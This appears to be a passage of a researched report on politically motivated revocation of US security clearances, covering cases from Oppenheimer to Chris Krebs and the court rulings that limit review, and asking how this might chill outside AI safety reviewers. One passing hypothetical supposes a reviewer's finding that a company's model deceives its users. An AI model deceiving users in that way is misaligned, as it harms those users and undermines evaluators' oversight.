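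In November CBS News, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang still held a security clearance and that officials had discussed revoking it (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say*). By then Trump had assured Nvidia's board that Huang was not a national security threat. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said he wasn't sure whether Huang had a clearance.

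On 3 December CNN reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance was no longer active. One source said the government had recently revoked it, but the reason was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Top-Level US Security Clearance*, which relays the report. The Energy Department had granted him a Q clearance, which covers nuclear weapons data, through Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2019. Officials reassessed his status when he joined the president's council. On the day of CNN's report, Huang told senators that he had held a clearance "in the past" and was "not sure" whether it was still valid, as Raw Story's *Jensen Huang's top-secret security clearance was quietly revoked after spy affair* (2026) recounts.

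The two reports are compatible if the revocation came between them. They could also describe different clearances, since CBS News did not specify a level. Because the revocation has only a single source, it is also possible that Huang's clearance lapsed instead. In any case, the government handled Huang's clearance much more quietly than Kendall's. A Pentagon spokesman announced Kendall's revocation within days of his last published remarks, while officials debated Huang's for some time and never announced the outcome. The allegations and agencies also differed, so comparing the two cases cannot show how much being on good terms with the president mattered.

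### Earlier presidents

Accusations of political revocation are much older than Trump's presidency. The most famous case is that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime work on the atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, under President Dwight Eisenhower, after a hearing on his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, many people took that opposition to mean he was anti-American.

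In 1989, under President George H. W. Bush, the Pentagon suspended the clearances of Richard Barlow, an analyst who had objected that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's ability to deliver nuclear weapons. An investigation later cleared him of the security allegations. Barlow had reached an expert judgment that was inconvenient to his superiors, as a safety reviewer might.

Republicans made similar complaints about the FBI under Biden. In 2022 the bureau suspended the clearance of Marcus Allen, a staff specialist, after he sent colleagues material questioning official accounts of the Capitol attack. It cited doubts about his allegiance to the United States under Guideline A, which is rarely used, and later revoked the clearance. In 2024 the FBI restored his clearance and agreed to provide back pay. His supporters see the settlement as proof of political bias, though an agency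 may also settle to avoid the cost of continuing a dispute.

In these three cases an agency acted against someone who worked for or advised it, and there was a file on the individual that others could later examine. Trump has instead named people himself, in groups, in published documents. No earlier president is known to have done this to a list of political opponents.

### Evidence about motive

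In some cases, Trump explicitly gave speech as a reason for revoking a clearance. He cited Brennan's television appearances and the laptop letter. His defenders can argue that these were abuses of an official reputation rather than ordinary opinions, but that only addresses whether the reason was good.

The grounds for the March 2025 memorandum have to be inferred, and the strongest evidence is the choice of names. Trump picked 15 people, most of whom had investigated, prosecuted, testified against or campaigned against him, and left other former officials with their clearances. The phrase "no longer in the national interest" does not explain that choice. Nor does the argument that people who have left government no longer need access, because Trump could then have ended it for all former officials, as some people proposed in 2018. Officials may have held adverse information about one or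 two of the people named, but the government did not claim this when it announced the decision.

For the 37 officials and Kendall, the government did allege misconduct, but outsiders cannot check the allegations without seeing evidence that may be classified. A revocation can also be retaliatory even when the breach was real. An official who leaked a secret might lose his clearance only because he was also a critic, while a friend of the president who did the same kept his. To detect that, an investigator would need to know how the government treated comparable breaches by people who were not critics.

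Those comparisons are mostly unavailable because agencies do not normally announce when they revoke a clearance, and around four million people hold one. The revocations that became public are largely those that officials chose to publicise or that the person affected contested, so they overstate how often politics plays a part. They may also miss quieter political cases, such as when an agency lets a consultancy expire. For the same reason, the lack of known cases involving outside AI reviewers is only limited evidence that none has happened.

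## What happens to experts who lose a clearance, and to those who watch?

An expert who loses a clearance loses any work that depended on it. For a contractor who handles classified material full-time, that can be the whole job, while a professor or a retired official may notice little difference. Colleagues who keep their clearances may start to speak more cautiously, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The expert's own losses are fairly easy to document, but the effect on colleagues is harder to show because people who decide to keep quiet rarely say so.

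### J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954

Oppenheimer is the closest historical match for an AI safety reviewer, because he was a technical adviser and the charges against him included advice he had given. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the panel recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

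By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets while they investigated. In December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb, gave Oppenheimer the choice of resigning or answering charges, and he refused to resign.

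Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, listed 24 charges in a letter. All but one concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and his dealings with security officers, mostly before and during the war. Some were serious. In 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him about a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer rejected the idea, but he waited months to report it and then gave Army security officers a false account. The remaining charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman made developing it national policy.

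A three-member board heard the case in Washington from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and sent Strauss reports of his conversations with his lawyers. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee, told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary, because an agency that no longer wants a consultant's advice can stop asking for it.

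All three board members found that Oppenheimer was loyal, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority wrote that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about employing him in future. Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented.

On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to restricted data. Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion, which cited defects in his character and his associations with communists. They expressly accepted that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion calling Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, a physicist and the only scientist on the commission, voted to reinstate his clearance.

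The official reasons changed between the two votes. The board's majority held Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him, while the commission's majority said it did not rely on that conduct and cited doubts about his honesty and his associations. The false account he gave in 1943 would concern an adjudicator today under the guideline on personal conduct. But officials had known about it for years, and the commission had cleared him in 1947 with much of the same information in his file.

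Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire on 30 June, the day after the commission's decision. If the commission had only wanted to keep him away from secrets, it could have let the contract lapse. Strauss's defenders could answer that Oppenheimer had insisted on a hearing, and that dropping the case would have left an accusation of spying unresolved.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Her department had inherited the commission's records and powers. She acted mainly because the commission had broken its own rules, but she also cited evidence of bias that had emerged since 1954. She concluded that the commission's leaders had been more concerned with discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear weapons than with protecting secrets. She reviewed how the commission reached its decision and did not reassess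 the original evidence.

J. Robert Oppenheimer kept his main job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966, but he never advised the government on secret matters again. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against him. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue in their biography *American Prometheus* (2005) that the case nevertheless warned scientists of the consequences of challenging government policy. Any advice that scientists decided not to give would have left few traces, so it would be harder to document than the protests.

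### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne, 2025

Like Oppenheimer, Chris Krebs got into trouble partly over a technical judgment. He headed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, when Trump lost the 2020 election. Days after the vote, the agency released a joint statement saying there was no evidence that any voting system had changed or lost votes, and Trump fired him.

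On 9 April 2025 Trump signed *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, a memorandum directing agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held. In it he accused Krebs of using CISA to censor conservative views on the election, COVID-19 and Hunter Biden's laptop, and of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". That denial was CISA's professional finding on a subject within its remit, and courts and Trump's attorney general had also found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. The memorandum presented no evidence for its accusations.

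Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", the cybersecurity company where Krebs was chief intelligence and public policy officer. The suspensions were to last until officials had reviewed whether the clearances were in the national interest, and the review had no deadline. In the memorandum, Trump accused nobody at the company except Krebs. On the same day he issued a similar order about Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official who had criticised him anonymously in print. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), that order covered clearance holders at the University of Pennsylvania.

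SentinelOne did not criticise the order. In *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025), it called the White House "a crucial collaborator" and promised to cooperate with the review. In April 2025, fewer than ten of its more than 2,700 employees (under 0.4 per cent) had clearances, and the company expected no material effect on its business.

Krebs left a week later. IT Brew's *After being targeted by Trump administration, Chris Krebs strikes out* (2025) quotes his email to colleagues, which said he had contacted the chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, as soon as the news broke and offered to resign. "This is my fight, not the company's," he wrote. The resignation took effect immediately, and SecurityWeek's *Krebs Exits SentinelOne After Security Clearance Pulled* reports that he insisted the decision was his alone. Uren (2025), a columnist on the legal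 site Lawfare, wrote that the memorandum forced him out. Both descriptions can be true, since an executive may freely choose to leave to spare his colleagues.

As well as revoking the clearance, Trump ordered the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to review Krebs's conduct in government, including whether he had disclosed classified information. The following month the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it had cancelled his membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds travellers through US border checks. A spokesperson said this was because he was "under active investigation by law enforcement agencies", according to CBS News' *Chris Krebs, ex-head of cybersecurity agency targeted by Trump*. A federal investigation is a good reason to leave a public company, with or without a clearance. Krebs told colleagues that the fight would need his complete attention.

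SentinelOne's losses are also hard to attribute to the clearances. Its shares fell 7 per cent the day after the order, more sharply than those of its competitors, according to Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025). Because so few of its staff held clearances, investors were more likely worried about what else the government might do to the company. SentinelOne reported revenue of $229 million for the quarter ending on 30 April, up 23 per cent on a year earlier. But the quarter ended three weeks after the order, and the company spreads subscription income over one to three years, so this figure would show little of any lost business.

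In its quarterly filing for the same period, SentinelOne listed the loss of clearances, including by "executive order", among the risks to its government sales, which had never been a significant share of its revenue. Its annual report the next year repeated the warning but left it out of the summary of its most material risks. By then, SentinelOne had grown to more than 2,900 employees.

### Why a small evaluator is more exposed

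SentinelOne could absorb the suspensions because almost nobody there needed a clearance. An organisation that tests AI models may be much smaller and, if it does classified testing, may rely on a few cleared specialists. Suppose an evaluator has 30 employees, four of whom hold clearances and do all its classified work. A colleague without a clearance publishes a harsh assessment of a developer's safeguards, and the president issues an order like the one against Krebs. All four lose access, and the classified work stops. Hiring people who already hold clearances would not help while the order covered everyone at the organisation.

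Government partners would have to find other experts. Vetting anyone who had never held a clearance would probably take months.

The memorandum also left "associated" undefined. In Krebs's case the term covered an employer, and in Taylor's a university. The microbiologist from the earlier sections works at a university, so she could lose her access over something written by a colleague in another department whom she has never met.

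This puts pressure on the employer as well as on the critic. A director who wants to protect the clearances of four specialists might ask a colleague to soften a report, or avoid hiring someone known for criticising the administration. Krebs left the company within a week, and a reviewer at a small nonprofit might feel more obliged to do the same. This pressure exists only where staff do classified work. Most outside evaluation consists of testing models under contract with developers, and evaluators that do only this have no clearances to lose.

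No AI evaluator is publicly known to have faced such an order. The example is an inference from the wording of the two orders and from how few people are allowed to do this work.

### The law firms that made agreements

Krebs compared his situation to that of the law firms Trump had punished that spring. He told The Wall Street Journal that the government was "pulling its levers to punish dissent", as Warminsky reports in *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying 'this is my fight'*. The firms are useful evidence because their reactions were public and many of them faced a similar threat at the same time.

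Trump's orders against the law firms generally directed agencies to suspend the clearances of the firms' employees. The orders also restricted those employees' entry to federal buildings, threatened the firms' government contracts and required other contractors to disclose any business with the firms. Most of the firms had employed lawyers who investigated Trump or had represented his opponents.

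Nine law firms settled with the White House in March and April 2025, promising a total of $940 million in free legal work for causes the administration supported. Paul Weiss settled first, pledging $40 million, and Trump withdrew his order against it. The other eight settled before he issued orders against them. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won in the trial courts.

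Most of the firms under a full order resisted, while eight firms that had only watched gave in. Those eight were a small and unusual group, so this is a less clear case than it seems of fear spreading from those punished to those who thought they might be next. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, although none of the ten largest by revenue did. Large firms with corporate clients had the most business to lose.

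Financial pressure also explains the agreements better than clearances do. Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues in an email that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. He argued that even winning in court would not have solved the main problem, which was that clients would see the firm as unwelcome in Washington. Several of the other firms were also facing federal questions about their diversity programmes. The agreements are good evidence that threats from the White House can change how professional organisations behave, but nobody can separate the effect of the clearance provisions from that of the other pressures.

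### Silence in the security industry

The reaction to the Krebs order is a closer comparison, because cybersecurity companies employ technical experts and some depend on government work. In the two days after the order, Reuters asked 33 of the largest US cybersecurity companies and three industry groups to comment on Trump's action against SentinelOne. Eleven companies, including Microsoft, where Krebs had once worked, declined, and 24 companies and groups did not respond. Only the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, commented. Its president, Michael Daniel, said the memorandum contained many falsehoods.

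Companies often decline to comment on politics, so their silence alone is weak evidence of fear. Reuters also has no baseline, because it did not ask the same companies about an earlier controversy. Two other pieces of evidence make fear a more likely explanation. Nextgov/FCW's *Former cyber official Chris Krebs to leave SentinelOne* (2025) reports that several professionals criticised the order in private conversations with the publication but would not speak publicly. An executive also told Reuters anonymously that people in his position could hardly expect gentler treatment than Krebs had received.

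Katie Moussouris, who founded a security company, told Reuters that "the risk is just too high" for a broader industry response. Neither she nor the executive identified clearances as the main concern, and they might equally have feared losing federal contracts or attracting an investigation. Krebs had been popular in the industry before. At a conference in 2021, when Trump had left office and supporting Krebs carried little risk, the organisers gave him a flight jacket with the words "FIRED BY TWEET" and the audience applauded his speech.

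The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, publicly urged the security community to defend Krebs. Advocacy groups like EFF have less to fear from losing a government contract than most of the companies Reuters called.

Anonymous surveys can reach individuals, not just the organisations and spokespeople whom reporters call. In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies. About 4,200 replied, and about 700 of those said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being ordered to, which is the behaviour that "chilling effect" describes. However, fewer than one in ten replied, and scientists worried about political interference were probably more likely to do so, so the result cannot give a rate for all government scientists. The questions were also about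 climate research, not clearances. A similar survey of clearance holders would be more informative if researchers questioned the same people before and after a publicised revocation, and included a comparison group without clearances.

### Accounts from people who lost their clearances

Harry Hannah was one of the 37 people on the list that Tulsi Gabbard posted in August 2025. He had worked in intelligence for 41 years, retired from the CIA in 2018 and then worked for a contractor. In *Purged by Tweet*, an essay The Steady State published a year after the list, he writes that he learned of the revocation from a friend's email and that nobody from the government had contacted him before or since. Officials told his employer to end his access, and he lost his job.

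Hannah writes that he received neither a statement of reasons nor a chance to reply, both of which contractors' employees normally get. He also writes that he was not a Russia analyst, had no part in the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and did not use social media.

Hannah concludes that the purpose was "to frighten everyone still serving into silence". He is well placed to describe what happened to him, but he cannot know Gabbard's motives, and he writes for an organisation of former officials that opposes many of Trump's policies. The friend who broke the news to him immediately asked what he had done, and whether his writings had been "that directly anti-Trump", so at least one colleague assumed that the list was a punishment for criticism.

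If others made the same assumption, they would have reason to write less. A list that seems arbitrary could also have the opposite effect. Hannah had posted nothing and lost his clearance anyway, so a colleague might decide that staying silent would not protect them.

Peter Van Buren, a former State Department employee, had written a critical book about the rebuilding of Iraq. On his blog We Meant Well (2018), he claims that the department revoked his clearance in 2011, under the Obama administration, to silence him and others. He also mocks commentators who called the action against Brennan unprecedented. His account gives only one side, and the department had its own complaints about him, including a link on his blog to a leaked diplomatic cable. Losing his clearance did not silence him, and he was still criticising the government in 2018.

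People who lose their clearances may have less reason to keep quiet, because the government has already carried out the threat. Hannah published his essay, Krebs gave interviews, and Zaid sued. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director whose clearance the White House threatened in 2018, wrote that losing it would have no effect "on what I say or write", according to Fortune (2018). He had already stopped attending classified briefings. These people are poor guides to how a mid-career analyst with a mortgage would react. Reporters can also find them because they chose to speak.

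In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's practice of suspending employees without pay while it reviewed their clearances, sometimes for many months. He warned that officials could misuse the process to push an employee into resigning, but he did not conclude that the FBI had done so to everyone affected.

### How far this applies to AI reviewers

An AI reviewer whose income depends on classified work resembles Hannah more than Hayden. A reviewer who is a professor and advises a federal agency a few days a year would lose that role and perhaps some standing if she lost her clearance, but she would keep her salary, as Oppenheimer did. Either reviewer might also worry about her colleagues' clearances, since the Krebs and Taylor orders extended to people who had done nothing.

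The subject of the criticism matters too. Most of the people targeted since 2018 had offended Trump personally or belonged to institutions he blamed for investigating him. Krebs had contradicted Trump about an election, which affected Trump far more directly than a finding that a company's model deceives its users would. A reviewer might reasonably think such a finding carries little risk, unless the developer is close to the president or the finding contradicts a claim by the administration.

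Outside groups still speak out about federal AI policy, as in their campaign for the unpublished testing framework. But an organisation can campaign for it without any cleared staff, so this is weak evidence about whether people who have seen the classified tests still speak out.

Self-censorship by a cleared reviewer would be hard to detect. Her duty of secrecy prevents her from publishing the evidence, so readers cannot tell whether a report is mild because the model is safe or because she was cautious. Only someone with access to the same tests, such as a government auditor, could compare her drafts with the final version or ask a second reviewer to judge the evidence without seeing her conclusions.

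## When will a court review a clearance decision?

Courts almost never decide whether someone is a security risk, so a person who loses a clearance cannot get it back by persuading a judge that she is trustworthy. Judges are more willing to check whether officials had authority for the procedure they used, or whether an agency followed its own binding rules. They disagree most about whether they can review claims that officials revoked a clearance to punish speech, or because of race or religion. The Supreme Court has never settled that question, so each regional federal appeals court, called a circuit, sets the rule for the trial courts below it.

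### Greene v. McElroy, 1959

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of ERCO, a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed forces. In December 1951 a military board revoked his clearances, citing reports that he had associated with communists and visited Russian embassy officials between 1943 and 1947. Greene told an appeal board that the suspect acquaintances were friends of his former wife, that he had not shared her views, and that he had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products. Company executives and military officers supported him, and the government called no witnesses. The appeal board cleared him for Secret work in January 1952.

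Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy withdrew Greene's access without a hearing. ERCO had no work he could do without it and dismissed him. He had been earning $18,000 a year and ended up working as an architectural draftsman for about $4,400. Another board gave him a hearing in 1954, but again relied on statements from people he could not question. Under the procedures of the time, board members did not know who the informants were either, and normally worked from an investigator's summary.

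The appeals court in Washington accepted that the government had harmed Greene, but held that only the executive branch was competent to decide who should have a clearance. The Supreme Court reversed in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone based on disputed facts, the person must have a chance to see the evidence and show that it is untrue. But he did not decide whether the Constitution guarantees this in clearance cases, ruling only that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away Greene's job without letting him confront his accusers.

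Justice Tom Clark dissented because he thought the case was simple: nobody has a constitutional right to see military secrets. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the result but not with all of Warren's reasoning, replied that the dispute was about procedure and that the decision did not entitle Greene to classified material.

The following year President Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10865, which lets contractors' employees cross-examine their accusers, with exceptions. Greene's case still helps someone whose agency omits procedural protections without authorisation. It helps much less against a president who orders a revocation personally, because he can authorise the omission himself. The person would then have to argue that the Constitution requires a hearing, a question Warren left undecided.

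### Department of the Navy v. Egan, 1988

The Navy denied Thomas Egan the clearance he needed for his new job as a labourer at its Trident submarine refit facility in Bremerton, Washington. It was concerned about his criminal convictions and his drinking, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988). Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had left out convictions more than seven years old because he did not think the employment form asked for them, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He also sent favourable reports from supervisors, but the Navy dismissed him anyway.

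Federal employees can appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency. In Egan's case, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the civil service laws allowed the board to review the substance of a clearance denial when it reviewed the resulting dismissal. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote for the majority, called this question "narrow". The board had ruled that the laws did not allow this. An appeals court disagreed, because Congress had not ruled out such a review and judges normally presume that people can appeal against official decisions. In February 1988 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by five votes to three.

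Blackmun relied partly on the president's constitutional power over national security information. He also argued that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, perhaps under pressure, and that outsiders lack the expertise to say how much risk is acceptable. The presumption in favour of review, he wrote, "runs aground" when it meets national security concerns such as these. The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance and whether it could have moved Egan to a job that did not need one.

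Justice Byron White dissented, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He agreed that the government has a compelling interest in protecting secrets but saw no need to rewrite the civil service laws to serve it. Those laws already let an agency that did not trust the board with a sensitive case bypass it, provided the agency gave the employee an internal hearing on the reasons for dismissal.

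The majority put a limit on its ruling. Blackmun wrote that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", but he did not explain how far Congress could go. The case also involved only a claim under a statute, so the justices did not decide whether a court could hear a claim that a revocation violated the Constitution.

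### Webster v. Doe, 1988

Less than four months later, the Supreme Court decided a case about a CIA employee who did make constitutional claims. John Doe, as the court called him, had joined the agency as a clerk-typist in 1973 and become a covert electronics technician. His performance reports rated him excellent or outstanding. In January 1982 he told a CIA security officer that he was gay. A polygraph examiner questioned him at length about his relationships and possible security violations, and told him he had answered truthfully.

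The agency's security office nevertheless decided that his homosexuality was a threat, without explaining why, and asked him to resign. When he refused, the CIA's director dismissed him under a 1947 law that let the director fire any employee "whenever he shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The agency also told Doe that if he applied for a job that required a clearance, it would tell the employer he was a security threat.

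In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts could review a claim that the director had violated Doe's constitutional rights, but not whether Doe's dismissal was necessary or advisable. Congress had left that judgment to the director, and a judge could test it only by cross-examining him about the nation's security. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court, because a law that left someone with no court for a plausible constitutional claim would itself raise a "serious constitutional question".

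The CIA objected that a lawsuit would let outsiders search through its affairs. Rehnquist answered that courts already heard job discrimination claims about the agency's hiring and promotion policies, and that the trial judge could limit what Doe's lawyers saw. The decision let Doe argue that he should have his job back, but did not restore it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this part, citing *Egan* and pointing out that the director's control over secrets comes mainly from the president's own constitutional power. Justice Antonin Scalia also dissented. He argued that some violations of the Constitution have no judicial remedy, and that officials must sometimes be left to keep their oath to uphold it without court review.

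*Egan* and *Webster* create opposite presumptions. Under *Egan*, outsiders may not review a clearance decision unless Congress clearly allows it, while under *Webster*, judges may hear a constitutional claim unless Congress clearly forbids it. Both seem to apply to a person who says that an agency revoked her clearance because she criticised the agency, and Congress has usually said nothing either way.

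### Two readings of Egan

Louis Fisher, a specialist on the separation of powers, read *Egan* narrowly in a 2009 paper for the Law Library of Congress. The Federation of American Scientists summarised the paper in 2018, when the White House threatened to revoke several critics' clearances. Fisher wrote that nothing in *Egan* "recognizes a plenary or exclusive power" of the president over classified information. He stressed that Blackmun had allowed for Congress to provide otherwise. The federation concluded that the president probably had the authority to revoke clearances to punish critics, but that Congress could prohibit it.

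Government lawyers have usually read the ruling much more broadly. According to an internal Justice Department document written in 1996 or later, the department's Civil Division and some US attorneys' offices argued that courts could not review clearance decisions even for discrimination. The Civil Rights Division and others in the department objected, partly because of *Webster*. The Solicitor General, who decides what the government argues before the Supreme Court, had not yet had occasion to take a position.

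Fisher's reading fits the question the justices answered, which was about an administrative board's powers under one set of laws. But the government can point to Blackmun's reasons. If outsiders cannot judge how risky someone is, that is true whether the person cites the Constitution or a statute. Blackmun, however, was discussing a decision about Egan's convictions and drinking, and a judge who asks whether officials were punishing speech may not need to decide how risky the employee is.

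### How the court reasoned in Lee v. Garland

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, adopted a broad reading in October 2024 in the case of Jason Lee, the FBI intelligence officer who had talked to reporters about polygraph practices. Lee alleged that the FBI had revoked his clearance because of his speech and his Chinese ancestry. The three judges had to assume the facts he alleged were true, and ruled against him without deciding whether the FBI had discriminated or retaliated.

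They began with Lee's claims under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The D.C. Circuit had already held in *Ryan v. Reno* (1999) that *Egan* bars such claims when they depend on a clearance decision. Lee tried to avoid this by saying he was challenging only the polygraph examinations. But he had missed the 45-day deadline for complaining about those, and his own lawyers had argued that the final revocation was the only decision he could have challenged.

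Katsas acknowledged in his opinion for the court that the constitutional claims were harder. The D.C. Circuit had several times declined to say whether *Egan* covered them, and *Webster* supported reviewing them. Katsas distinguished *Webster* on the ground that it concerned a power to fire employees that Congress had given the CIA director by statute, while revoking a clearance is an exercise of the president's own "core" power under Article II.

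From this he derived a clear statement rule, under which a court will read a statute as limiting a presidential power only if Congress says so plainly. Ordinary laws that apply across the government, such as Title VII, the civil service laws and the Administrative Procedure Act, do not mention clearances plainly enough to meet this rule. Katsas found that Congress had neither restricted clearance decisions nor made them reviewable.

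Congress's silence disposed of the statutory claims but not the constitutional ones, which do not depend on a statute. For those Katsas turned to the political question doctrine, under which judges decline to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question, any one of which is enough. Katsas relied on two of them:

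- **The Constitution gives the decision to another branch.** Katsas cited *Egan*, the long practice of presidents keeping secrets, and the harm that disclosure could do.
- **Judges have no workable standard for deciding.** To rule on Lee's claims, they would have to ask what had motivated the officials and whether their reasons were good enough. Lee complained, for example, that examiners had asked about his knowledge of Chinese dialects. Katsas wrote that judges could not second-guess whether such questions were relevant to trusting him with secrets.

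The ruling does not cover every dispute about clearances. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge to questions about drug use and mental health on clearance forms, although it upheld the questions. Katsas distinguished that case because the employees objected to having to disclose private facts, whatever the agency later decided about them, and did not ask the court to reverse a revocation.

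Lee had also sued the polygraph examiner personally for retaliating against his speech. That claim would have failed even without *Egan*, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people cannot get damages from federal officials for First Amendment retaliation. So even if a higher court overruled *Lee*, a reviewer who lost her clearance for her opinions could ask a judge to reinstate it but could not collect damages from the official responsible.

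### Did Lee go too far?

In *National Security or Nothing to See?*, a Stanford Law Review essay, Singh argues that Katsas erased the difference between the substance of a clearance judgment and the motive behind it. Judges may be unable to say whether a person is too risky, but they routinely decide whether an employer retaliated or discriminated. They can also keep classified evidence secret by limiting what the parties may demand from each other. Singh worries most that the ruling lets a president abuse the clearance power without review by picking out critics one at a time. Openly punishing a whole group may still be reviewable, as one trial judge found in a case about Trump's orders against law firms.

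She argues that Brennan could arguably have sued in 2018, because the D.C. Circuit had left the constitutional question open. She thinks the people named in the March 2025 memorandum are in a different position, because *Lee* protects the president against most such suits, even if he acted out of political hostility. The practical change may be smaller than this suggests. Goldberg's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, written before *Lee*, found that the D.C. Circuit had never entertained a constitutional challenge to an individual clearance decision.

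Katsas's argument about workable standards fits Lee's case better than Brennan's. Lee had failed two polygraph examinations years before the failure he blamed on his speech, and a judge would have had to decide how much the earlier failures mattered. In Brennan's case, the White House announced that his television appearances were part of the reason for its decision, so a judge could have identified the motive from the statement. But the government can usually defend itself in retaliation cases by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, and a judge assessing that defense would have had to weigh Brennan's alleged dishonesty to Congress as a security risk. Katsas's other argument, that the Constitution gives the decision to the president, applies equally to both men.

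The ruling still leaves Congress a role. A post on Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a legal blog, observed that the court's reasoning was sweeping but that it ultimately applied a narrower rule, under which Congress must speak clearly to restrict the president's power over clearances. Fisher read Blackmun's words in a similar way. Katsas and Fisher would still disagree about the extent of the president's power, since Katsas treats it as part of the president's core authority and Fisher denies that it is exclusive.

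### Where other courts draw the line

Outside Washington, judges also refuse to reassess how risky someone is, but they differ over which claims would require it.

In *Mowery v. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency* (2022), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, judged an agency's decision by its substance rather than its label. Nathan Mowery had applied for a temporary assignment at the CIA, which stopped processing him after a psychological evaluation. He alleged religious discrimination and retaliation under Title VII. The CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, which might have taken the case outside *Egan*. But the evaluation had covered his reliability, judgment and ability to protect secrets, and the judges treated it as the same kind of prediction as a clearance decision, as the National Law Review explains. Mowery had received no detailed reasons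 and had no internal appeal, but this did not change the outcome.

The Fourth Circuit did note that an agency may have to follow its own regulations, but Mowery could not rely on this because he had not identified a regulation that the CIA broke.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is stricter. In *Hill v. White* (2003) it held that courts cannot review even the early stages of a clearance case, such as a suspension or an investigation. On 18 June 2026, Judge Kyle Dudek of the federal trial court in central Florida applied that rule to Kelli-Ann Reilly, a financial analyst who had worked at the FBI for 26 years.

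According to her complaint, Reilly told her supervisor that the 2020 election had involved irregularities and that the courts might lawfully overturn the result. Within a month the FBI suspended her clearance and put her on unpaid leave, saying she had repeated baseless conspiracy theories and might be vulnerable to manipulation. Investigators also asked her about the origin of COVID-19, masks and Jeffrey Epstein. The bureau revoked her clearance in June 2021 after investigators described her as "delusional", and she took early retirement. She sued for political retaliation and denial of due process. The FBI denied that politics had played any part.

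Dudek called Reilly's allegations "profoundly troubling" but dismissed the case, according to extracts from his opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used*. To decide who was telling the truth, he would have had to make the FBI explain its reasons. He acknowledged that a handful of courts had allowed constitutional claims, but those rulings did not bind him. He said Congress or a higher court could change the rule. The FBI revoked Reilly's clearance under Biden, and she says it did so because she supported Trump. *Hill* protected that decision from review, as *Lee* protects the Trump administration's.

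Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist at a Pennsylvania laboratory that designs naval reactors, lost a comparable case. He had publicly criticised the FBI and US foreign policy before the Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008. The department's second-ranking official cancelled his hearing, citing national security. In 2010 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, accepted that it could hear constitutional claims but ruled that he could not win on retaliation, because proving the department's motive would require the court to examine the merits of its decision. So even where courts will hear constitutional claims, a critic may be unable to prove retaliation.

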